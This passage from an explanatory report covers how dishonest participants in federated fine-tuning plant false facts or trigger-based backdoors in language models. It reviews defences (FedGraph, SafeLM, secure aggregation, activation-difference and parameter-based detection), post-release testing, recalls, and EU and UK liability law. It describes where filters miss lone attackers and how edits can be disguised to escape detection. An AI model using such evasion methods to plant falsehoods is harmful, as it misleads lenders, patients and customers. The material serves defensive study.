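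similarity = (Δᵢ · Δⱼ) / (‖Δᵢ‖ × ‖Δⱼ‖)

The similarity between two participants' updates is 1 when the updates point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common. The coordinator links two participants if their similarity is above 0.8. It then measures how many links each participant has, how often it lies on the shortest route between two others, and how close it is to everyone else in the network. It groups participants by these three numbers and excludes those outside the majority group.

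In one round the researchers describe, the four dishonest participants were all linked to one another, and the six honest ones had no links. In another, the honest participants were also all linked to one another. The method therefore depends on most participants being honest, because links alone don't show which group is dishonest.

Chen, Xu and colleagues tested FedGraph with ten participants, four of them dishonest, against five attacks that used triggers. In the main comparison, which used a Llama model and a trigger that made it insult the user, FedGraph caught dishonest participants 95.5% of the time and wrongly excluded honest ones 2.3% of the time. FLAME, one of the rules that failed against ShadeEdit, caught less than a third of the dishonest participants in every attack and excluded about half of the honest ones.

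Some of the paper's results contradict its summary, which says that attack success consistently fell below 10%. In attacks meant to make models misjudge whether a film review was positive, the success rate stayed between 29% and 50%. The rate was about as high when the trigger was absent, so many of these misjudgements were probably ordinary mistakes. Some results on other tasks also exceeded 10%, such as a 21% success rate for one attack that made a model answer forbidden questions.

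FedGraph relies on agreement among dishonest participants, so it should have no signal when there is only one, which is the case that matters most to a small consortium. The researchers' tests with fewer attackers support this. The ranges cover the five attacks.

| Dishonest participants out of ten | Caught | Honest ones wrongly excluded | Attack success, plain average | Attack success, FedGraph |
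|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | 8–14% | 0–37% | 0–1% |
| 2 | 80–90% | 3–13% | 2–36% | 0% |
| 3 | 17–80% | 4–10% | 4–73% | 0–34% |
| 4 | 93–100% | 0–5% | 44–92% | 0% |

Over ten rounds, the filter would exclude a lone attacker's update three or four times and accept it in the other rounds. It would also exclude about one of the nine honest participants in each round. The filter presumably catches the attacker in some rounds because the attacker's update sometimes stands apart from the main group.

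Chen, Xu and colleagues reply that a lone attacker achieves little, since success averaged only about 10% even without a defence. That holds for their attacks, but Zhang and colleagues planted the apple-seed claim with one dishonest participant in ten under plain averaging, so a consortium shouldn't count on a lone attacker being weak. The success rates are also erratic. One attack succeeded 36% of the time with two dishonest participants but 4% with three, which suggests that chance strongly affects each figure. FedGraph has no published test on false claims without a trigger.

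The defence made each round about 20% longer in a federation of 50, mostly because the coordinator has to compare every pair of updates, as it does for Multi-Krum. The researchers also tried adding heavy random noise to the updates, which stopped every attack but made the model write gibberish.

### Checking answers against documents

*SafeLM* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) combined several defences and measured factual errors directly. The system protects the training and also checks the finished model's answers. It looks up documents relevant to each statement, and a second model judges whether they support it. If they don't, the system declines to answer or writes a new answer using the documents.

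In summaries of news articles, 34.7% of an ordinary fine-tuned model's claims had no basis. Adding document retrieval alone cut this to 21.3%, and the full system cut it to 20.5%, so retrieval accounts for 13.4 of the 14.2 points gained. The other parts helped more on a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, where accuracy was 31.2% for the ordinary model, 39.1% with retrieval and 46.1% with the full system. It is hard to tell how much each part contributed, because two tables give different error rates for summaries with the answer check switched off, 23.1% and 33.5%.

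Nobody had planted these hallucinations. In a separate test, Mohammad and Bayazıt cut the success rate of planted behaviour from 91.3% to 6.8%, but that behaviour relied on a trigger. The check on answers might well stop a planted claim too, as supplying a correction did in Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire test, but only where the documents cover the subject.

### What privacy hides from the coordinator

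The filters need access to each member's update, but members have good reason to hide their updates, which can reveal the data behind them. In one experiment by Mohammad and Bayazıt, an attacker could work out 98.7% of the training labels from unprotected updates. In their *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor warn against assuming that what participants send is anonymous.

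Secure aggregation solves this by showing the coordinator only the total. Suppose three banks have updates of +0.02, −0.01 and +0.26. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. If the secret numbers are 3, 1 and 5, the banks might send 4.02, 1.99 and −5.74. These figures still add up to 0.27, the true total, so the coordinator can calculate the average, but it cannot tell that one bank's update was +0.26.

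This rules out the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum in their usual forms, along with FedGraph and the classifier. The coordinator can't even check that each update is below a size limit. Retraining the model and checking its answers still work, because they need only the finished model. ProtegoFed also avoids most of the conflict, since each member inspects its own examples and sends an average that doesn't correspond to any single example.

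A defence can combine some robustness with some privacy. SafeLM reduces every number in an update to +1 or −1 before encrypting it. The median of such values is the majority value, which the coordinator can work out from the total, so it can apply a robust rule without seeing any one member's update. The method loses all information about how large each change was, and it would need proof that every hidden value is +1 or −1. Someone other than the coordinator would also have to hold the key, or the coordinator could decrypt the updates one by one.

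Alternatively, several servers can run a filter together on scrambled updates, so that none of them sees the originals. This takes more computation, and the servers' owners must not collude. A coordinator could also add up the updates in small groups and compare the totals. Ten banks in pairs would produce five totals, but rejecting a suspicious pair would mean rejecting an honest bank too.

The simplest option for a consortium may be to let a coordinator that every member trusts see the updates. The banks would then rely on a contract to protect their customers' data, and some may have joined because they wanted to avoid that.

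### Vetting, logs and contracts

Some gaps in these filters are easier to close with organisational measures than with mathematical ones. None of the measures below has a measured success rate, but they apply to both false claims and triggers.

Vetting matters most for preventing one participant from joining under several names. Every robust rule assumes an honest majority or something close to it, and that assumption fails if one company can hold several identities. A consortium can check who owns a company before admitting it, which is hardly possible with millions of phones. It can also ask who prepares each member's training data and require a second person to approve the data. That would hinder a lone employee with a grudge, the kind of attacker FedGraph is worst at catching.

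Logs would help once someone suspects a claim is false. If the coordinator kept the model from every round, it could find the round in which the false answer first appeared. If it also kept the members' updates, it could rerun that round without each member in turn and see whose absence removed the false answer. Removing that member's influence completely takes longer, because everyone trained on the altered model in later rounds. With ten members and 20 rounds, retraining from the start without each member in turn would take 200 rounds.

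This could still be possible with secure aggregation. Each member could keep its own updates and data, and give the coordinator only a digital fingerprint of them in each round. The coordinator could learn nothing useful from the fingerprint alone. In a dispute, the member would have to produce the originals, and the coordinator could use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had changed them since.

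A member will produce them only if a contract obliges it to. The contract could also require members to report break-ins promptly, record where each batch of data came from, and let an outside auditor read the relevant examples when a claim is in doubt. An auditor who can read the data can compare a statement with the facts, which no filter on updates can do. This takes staff time, and a small hospital might decide that the shared model isn't worth the effort.

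## Checks after release and responsibility for errors

An auditor who can read the members' data may help a consortium, but a small lender or clinic that only receives the finished model has no right to read that data. It can test the model, check its answers and, if the base model is open-weight, compare the finished model with it. All of these checks can miss a false claim, so it also matters who has to pay when they do.

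### Why a good score proves little

Most buyers look first at a benchmark score. If a planted claim makes a model miss one of the 14,042 MMLU questions that Tian and Rizoiu used, its score falls by 0.007 percentage points. When they compared a model trained on false capitals with its truthfully trained copy, the margin of error on the difference was about ±0.55 points. The false training would have had to make the model miss about 75 more questions before anyone could distinguish the loss from chance.

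Scores for single subjects are slightly more informative. Compared with the original model, the one trained on false capitals lost 12 points on questions about global facts, while one trained on false statements about the spleen lost 2. In anatomy, the spleen model lost 15.6 points and the capitals model 10.4. These differences give a tester only weak hints about where to look, because both models also lost at least 10 points in abstract algebra, which has nothing to do with either falsehood.

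Medical benchmarks have the same weakness. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, put false medical text into the Pile, a popular collection of training data. Corrupting 0.001% of the data was enough to make a model significantly more likely to produce harmful medical content, according to NYU Langone, the hospital group where the team works. The most popular open benchmarks did not identify the poisoned models. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) reports much the same for direct changes to a model. Its researchers altered 1.1% of a model's parameters to insert false biomedical facts, tested 1,025 of these facts, and found that the model did as well as before on other biomedical tasks. Neither team used a federation, so their results show that benchmarks can miss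 false facts in a model, but not how easily a participant in a federation could insert them.

Alber and colleagues also built a program that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of relations between medical concepts, such as which drug treats which disease. The program flags any relation in an answer that the graph doesn't support. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models, in nearly real time. It works with any model and runs on ordinary computers.

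That is a good result, but 81 of every 1,000 harmful passages would still get through. A hospital would also need to know how often the check flags correct answers, because staff soon learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong. The method also works only if someone has entered the facts in a database. Medicine has large databases of settled relations, but no public database lists what a small private manufacturer owes its bank.

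### Comparing the model with its original

A user can also look for signs of tampering inside the model, unlike a customer of a closed model, who can only ask it questions. The two main methods need both the original model and the altered one. Anyone can download the original if the base is open-weight, but the user needs to know which version the consortium started from. A consortium that started from a private model would have to supply that model.

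*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* compares the two models' activations, the internal values they compute as they read. The researchers gave both models 10,000 ordinary web texts and recorded the activations in a middle layer for the first five tokens of each. They then averaged the difference at each position:

δ = average of (h_trained − h_original)

The texts had no connection with the training data, yet δ often indicated the data's subject. The researchers converted δ into the words it most resembled. They also added a multiple of it to the activations while the model wrote, which pushed its output towards the training material. One model had learned false advice about baking cakes. The words closest to its δ included "culinary", and when asked for a joke, it wrote about a cake-baking method.

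To measure how useful this was, the researchers gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained to do. Twenty of the models had learned false facts. A separate model graded the agent's guesses from 1 to 5.

| What the agent could use | General subject right (grade 2 or more) | Most details right (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
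| Activation differences and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| 50 questions to the models | 39% | 1% |

The 91% is less impressive than it looks, because the agent could earn a grade of 2 for a false fact by naming its topic. A tester who knows that somebody trained a model on cake baking doesn't know the false oven temperature, but knows what to ask about.

The bigger problem is dilution. Adding one unrelated document for every ten false ones weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above grade 2. Slocum and colleagues also used equal amounts, and their false facts still took hold firmly. One dishonest bank among ten would usually contribute a much smaller share, so this method would probably miss its claim, and finding nothing is only weak evidence that a model is clean.

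Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, worked from the parameters instead. They were concerned that if a company edited a model to remove someone's phone number, an outsider could compare the parameters before and after the edit and find out whose number it was. The same method would let an inspector identify a planted fact.

It exploits the way ROME and MEMIT link the vector k of each edited subject to a new value. Subtracting the old matrix from the new one gives the change, ΔW. When someone edits N facts at once, ΔW contains N independent patterns, so the inspector can count the edits. After a correction for how the model's vectors are normally distributed, those patterns span the same space as the edited subjects' vectors. The inspector then takes a list of candidate subjects, finds each one's vector in the original model and calculates

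score = ‖Vᵀk‖ / ‖k‖

where the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the space. The score is 1 for a vector that lies wholly inside the space and 0 for one at right angles to it. The N candidates with the highest scores are probably the edited subjects.

To find out what the edit changed about each subject, the inspector tries many unfinished sentences in both models and looks for the one where the altered model is far more certain of the next word than the original. The inspector then has both models finish that sentence to see the old answer and the new one.

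Sun and colleagues tested three models of 6 to 8 billion parameters, with 10 to 100 edits at a time. They identified 93 to 100% of the edited subjects. On the CounterFact test set, the right sentence came first in 35 to 57% of cases and was among the top 20 in 94 to 99%. On a harder set of questions, it came first in 4 to 40%. An inspector who could see the models' output probabilities but not their parameters found as few as 43% of the subjects when there were 100 edits.

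These figures are much better than any reported for activation differences, but the inspector needs more information. Besides having both models, they must know which editing method the attacker used and have a list of candidate subjects that includes the right one. A bank could list its borrowers, and a hospital could list its drugs. Sun and colleagues also describe a way to disguise the subjects with little loss to the edit's effectiveness, so a careful attacker might escape detection.

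Federated training is a further obstacle. Sun and colleagues examined models changed only by the edits, whereas a federated model also contains every honest update from every round. The attacker's patterns would be mixed in with these, and counting patterns wouldn't help, since an adapter limits the number of patterns in honest changes too. The method might work better on single updates, if the coordinator had kept them, but nobody has tested this.

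### Testing the facts that matter

Users who can't find the false claim inside the model can still test its answers on the subjects they depend on. If a lender relies on 10,000 facts and one is false, a random test of 500 has only a 5% chance of including the false one. The lender should therefore test the whole list, or at least every fact on which money depends. A program can do this overnight if the lender has the correct answers.

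Testers should ask each question in several wordings. If a fading claim appears in a fifth of answers and each wording is an independent chance to find it, three wordings would reveal it about half the time and ten would reveal it 89% of the time. Testers should also have the model write its answers in full. In three families of models, Tian and Rizoiu found some models that rated the true capital above the false one but still gave the false one when they wrote freely. They found no cases of the reverse.

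If the lender has no list of correct answers, it can ask the base model the same questions and have someone review the answers that differ. This could take a lot of staff time, because many of the differences will be improvements that the training was meant to produce. The lender should repeat its tests whenever it installs a new version, and include tasks in which a program acts on the answers, since a model can answer correctly and still lead to a wrong decision.

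### Answering from documents

Testing can't cover every question, so a service can also search a collection of documents for each question and have the model answer from the relevant text, with a link to the source. A planted claim can then affect the answer only when the search finds nothing relevant or the model doesn't use the text that was found.

In the invented example of the ten banks, 100,000 questions about a fund's exit fee produced 80,000 false answers and a loss of £800,000. If the search finds the fund's price list for 90% of the questions and the model uses it in 95% of those cases, the remaining answers would still be false 80% of the time. There would be 8,000 false answers where the search failed and 3,600 where the model did not use the list, and the loss would fall to £116,000.

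The collection has to be one the attacker can't add to. A bank that searched the open web would be exposed to the kind of fabricated article that reversed many forecasts in Zhang and Stadie's experiments. For something as simple as a fee, it would be safer still to copy the figure from a database instead of letting the model write it.

### Correcting a model

A user who knows which claim is false can train the model on the correct facts, though this can still leave damage behind. Ordinary training on other subjects does not reliably remove the claim.

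In the harder version of their repair experiment, Tian and Rizoiu found 696 boards out of 825 where the repaired model preferred the true capital in all five direct tests but the program still picked the wrong card. Only 25 picks went to the planted capital. The model had mostly lost the ability to answer the game's questions, and answered "true" about equally often whether that was right or wrong. In Llama and Gemma models, the same correction also spoiled decisions in copies that had never learned a falsehood. A user who corrects a model should therefore repeat all the earlier tests, not just the one it failed.

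Restoring a version of the model from before the attack avoids this, if the consortium kept one and can tell when the attack began. Until a replacement is ready, the service can intercept questions on the affected subject and return an answer that a person has checked. It should match questions by subject rather than exact wording, since a false story can survive in several versions, as the one about the bushfires did.

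### Signatures and recall

Users can replace a bad model only if they know they have it, and a digital signature helps them find out. The consortium calculates a short fingerprint of the model file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The signature doesn't show that the model's answers are true.

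A signed record is more useful when it also lists the base model, the members, the training dates and the tests. If a firm compresses or retrains the model, its fingerprint changes, so the firm has to sign a new record that names the version it started from. A lender could then follow these records back and learn that its loan software contains a model the consortium has withdrawn.

The consortium can't delete copies that people have downloaded, and taking the file off a public site only prevents new downloads, so it has to rely on warnings. If, hypothetically, each firm warned 80% of its own customers, a warning would reach 64% of those two steps from the consortium and 51% of those three steps away. This suggests that a consortium should keep its own list of everyone who has the model, as carmakers do for recalls.

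A recall also has to deal with decisions people have already made. The ten banks would need to search their stored conversations for questions about the fund and write to the customers who received the false answer. A bank that does not store conversations, perhaps for privacy reasons, would have to write to everyone who bought the fund.

### The firm that gave the answer

A harmed customer will normally complain to the firm whose service gave the false answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), for example, the airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about refunds on bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told people, and ordered the airline to pay.

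Financial supervisors take a similar approach. Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a bank that buys computing services stays fully responsible for meeting its legal duties. It must also keep a register of its suppliers and plan how to stop using them. If a consortium's coordinator is a separate company that runs the model for its members, these rules probably cover it. They fit less well when a bank downloads a free model, because there may be no supplier and no contract.

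In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk have applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own approved models to calculate capital. These banks should list their models, have independent staff validate them, and hold outside models to the same standard as their own. The principles don't mention planted facts, but a supervisor could fairly ask a bank how it had tested the answers its lending staff got from a shared model.

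### Product liability

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Products released before then, including language models, remain under the 1985 rules.

Under the new directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can presume a defect if the maker refuses to hand over evidence, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. A maker's liability to the victim isn't reduced because someone else also contributed to the damage. So if a false dose planted in the model injured a patient, the company that sold the medical software could not avoid liability by blaming a dishonest hospital, though it could try to recover the money from that hospital.

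The directive has two large gaps. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. The customers who paid a hidden exit fee would have no claim under it, and neither would a company wrongly refused a bank loan. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any business. This protects a volunteer who publishes a model, but not a company that builds the model into a product it sells.

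It is also unclear whether false information counts as a defect. In *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction, but the court ruled under the old directive that the newspaper was not a defective product. The new directive's introduction likewise states that information is not a product. A court might well treat medical software differently because the software's purpose is to give reliable answers, but that question is still open.

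### The AI Act and the makers of models

The EU's AI Act has one set of duties for general-purpose models, which include most large language models, and another for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, makers of general-purpose models have had to document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine makers since 2 August 2026. Makers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess wider risks and protect the models from attack. These duties don't require anyone to check that a model's individual facts are true. Makers of free open-source models are also exempt from much of the documentation.

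Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the Act does not settle who is responsible after someone fine-tunes such a model. To address this, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a maker's duties to whoever modifies a model only if the change is significant, meaning it used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Even then, they need to document only the modification.

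Few federations would come near that threshold. The 65-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, and the computing power needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. A consortium would have to fine-tune it on about 470 billion tokens to use a third of the original computing power. Ten banks with 10 million tokens each would use about 0.007%. Slocum and colleagues planted firm false beliefs in a model of similar size with at most 5 million tokens per claim, so although the threshold spares small developers paperwork, as intended, it is a very poor guide to whether a model's facts have changed.

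If a consortium built its own general-purpose model, the coordinator or the consortium itself would typically be responsible for it, depending on the contracts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The law firm Freshfields reads the guidelines the same way. A site that only hosts the model doesn't become responsible for it. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

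### The delayed rules on poisoning

The Act's rule on poisoning is in Article 15, which covers only high-risk systems. Euronews (2025) gives assessing loan applications as an example of a high-risk use. A chatbot that only tells customers about fees probably does not qualify. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data or pre-trained components. These duties apply to the whole system and not only to the model, according to the European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, which was written when the law was still a proposal. The developer of a loan system would therefore have to consider whether the shared model inside it was poisoned.

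Article 15 might not fully cover a federation, because it requires systems to withstand "unauthorised third parties" and a dishonest member of a consortium has permission to send updates. But the article's sentence on poisoning doesn't contain that phrase, so a court could easily apply that sentence to insiders as well.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards weren't ready. The delay covers Article 15, Article 25 (who becomes responsible for a system after changing it) and Article 26 (the duties of firms that use one).

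| Rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| British principles on model risk | Have applied to some banks since May 2024 |
| EU rules on banks' technology suppliers | Have applied since January 2025 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Have applied since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| New Product Liability Directive | Covers products released after 9 December 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses such as assessing loans | Delayed to 2 December 2027 |
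| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products such as some medical devices | Delayed to 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use when the rules start will be largely exempt from them. A bank that introduced a loan system in November 2027 could keep it without meeting Article 15 as long as it didn't change the design significantly. Public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. It isn't clear whether replacing the language model inside the system would count as a significant change. If it did, some banks might put off replacing a doubtful model to avoid the extra duties.

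The regulation also strengthens the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. The office can order the companies it supervises to keep all their data and documents, which could preserve evidence of an attack. It can also withdraw or recall an AI system. But an order from the office would work no better than one from the consortium on copies that nobody can trace.

### Recovering the money

The dishonest participant deserves most of the blame but may be the hardest to hold liable. The other members would have to show which update introduced the false claim and, in many legal systems, that the participant was at least careless. A participating bank that had been hacked could reply that it was a victim too. The maker of the base model has the strongest defence, because anyone can download the original model and confirm that it gave the right answer.

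That leaves the coordinator and the firms that used the model. A coordinator that promised to screen updates or test the finished model, and didn't, would have broken its contract. If it did everything it promised and the false claim still got through, the firms would probably bear the loss themselves. Members could agree beforehand to share it. In the exit fee example, ten banks would pay £80,000 each, rather than most of the £800,000 loss falling on whichever bank had sold the fund to the most customers. Sharing would also give every member a reason to pay for better checks, though it wouldn't help a lender that had downloaded the model for free without joining the consortium.
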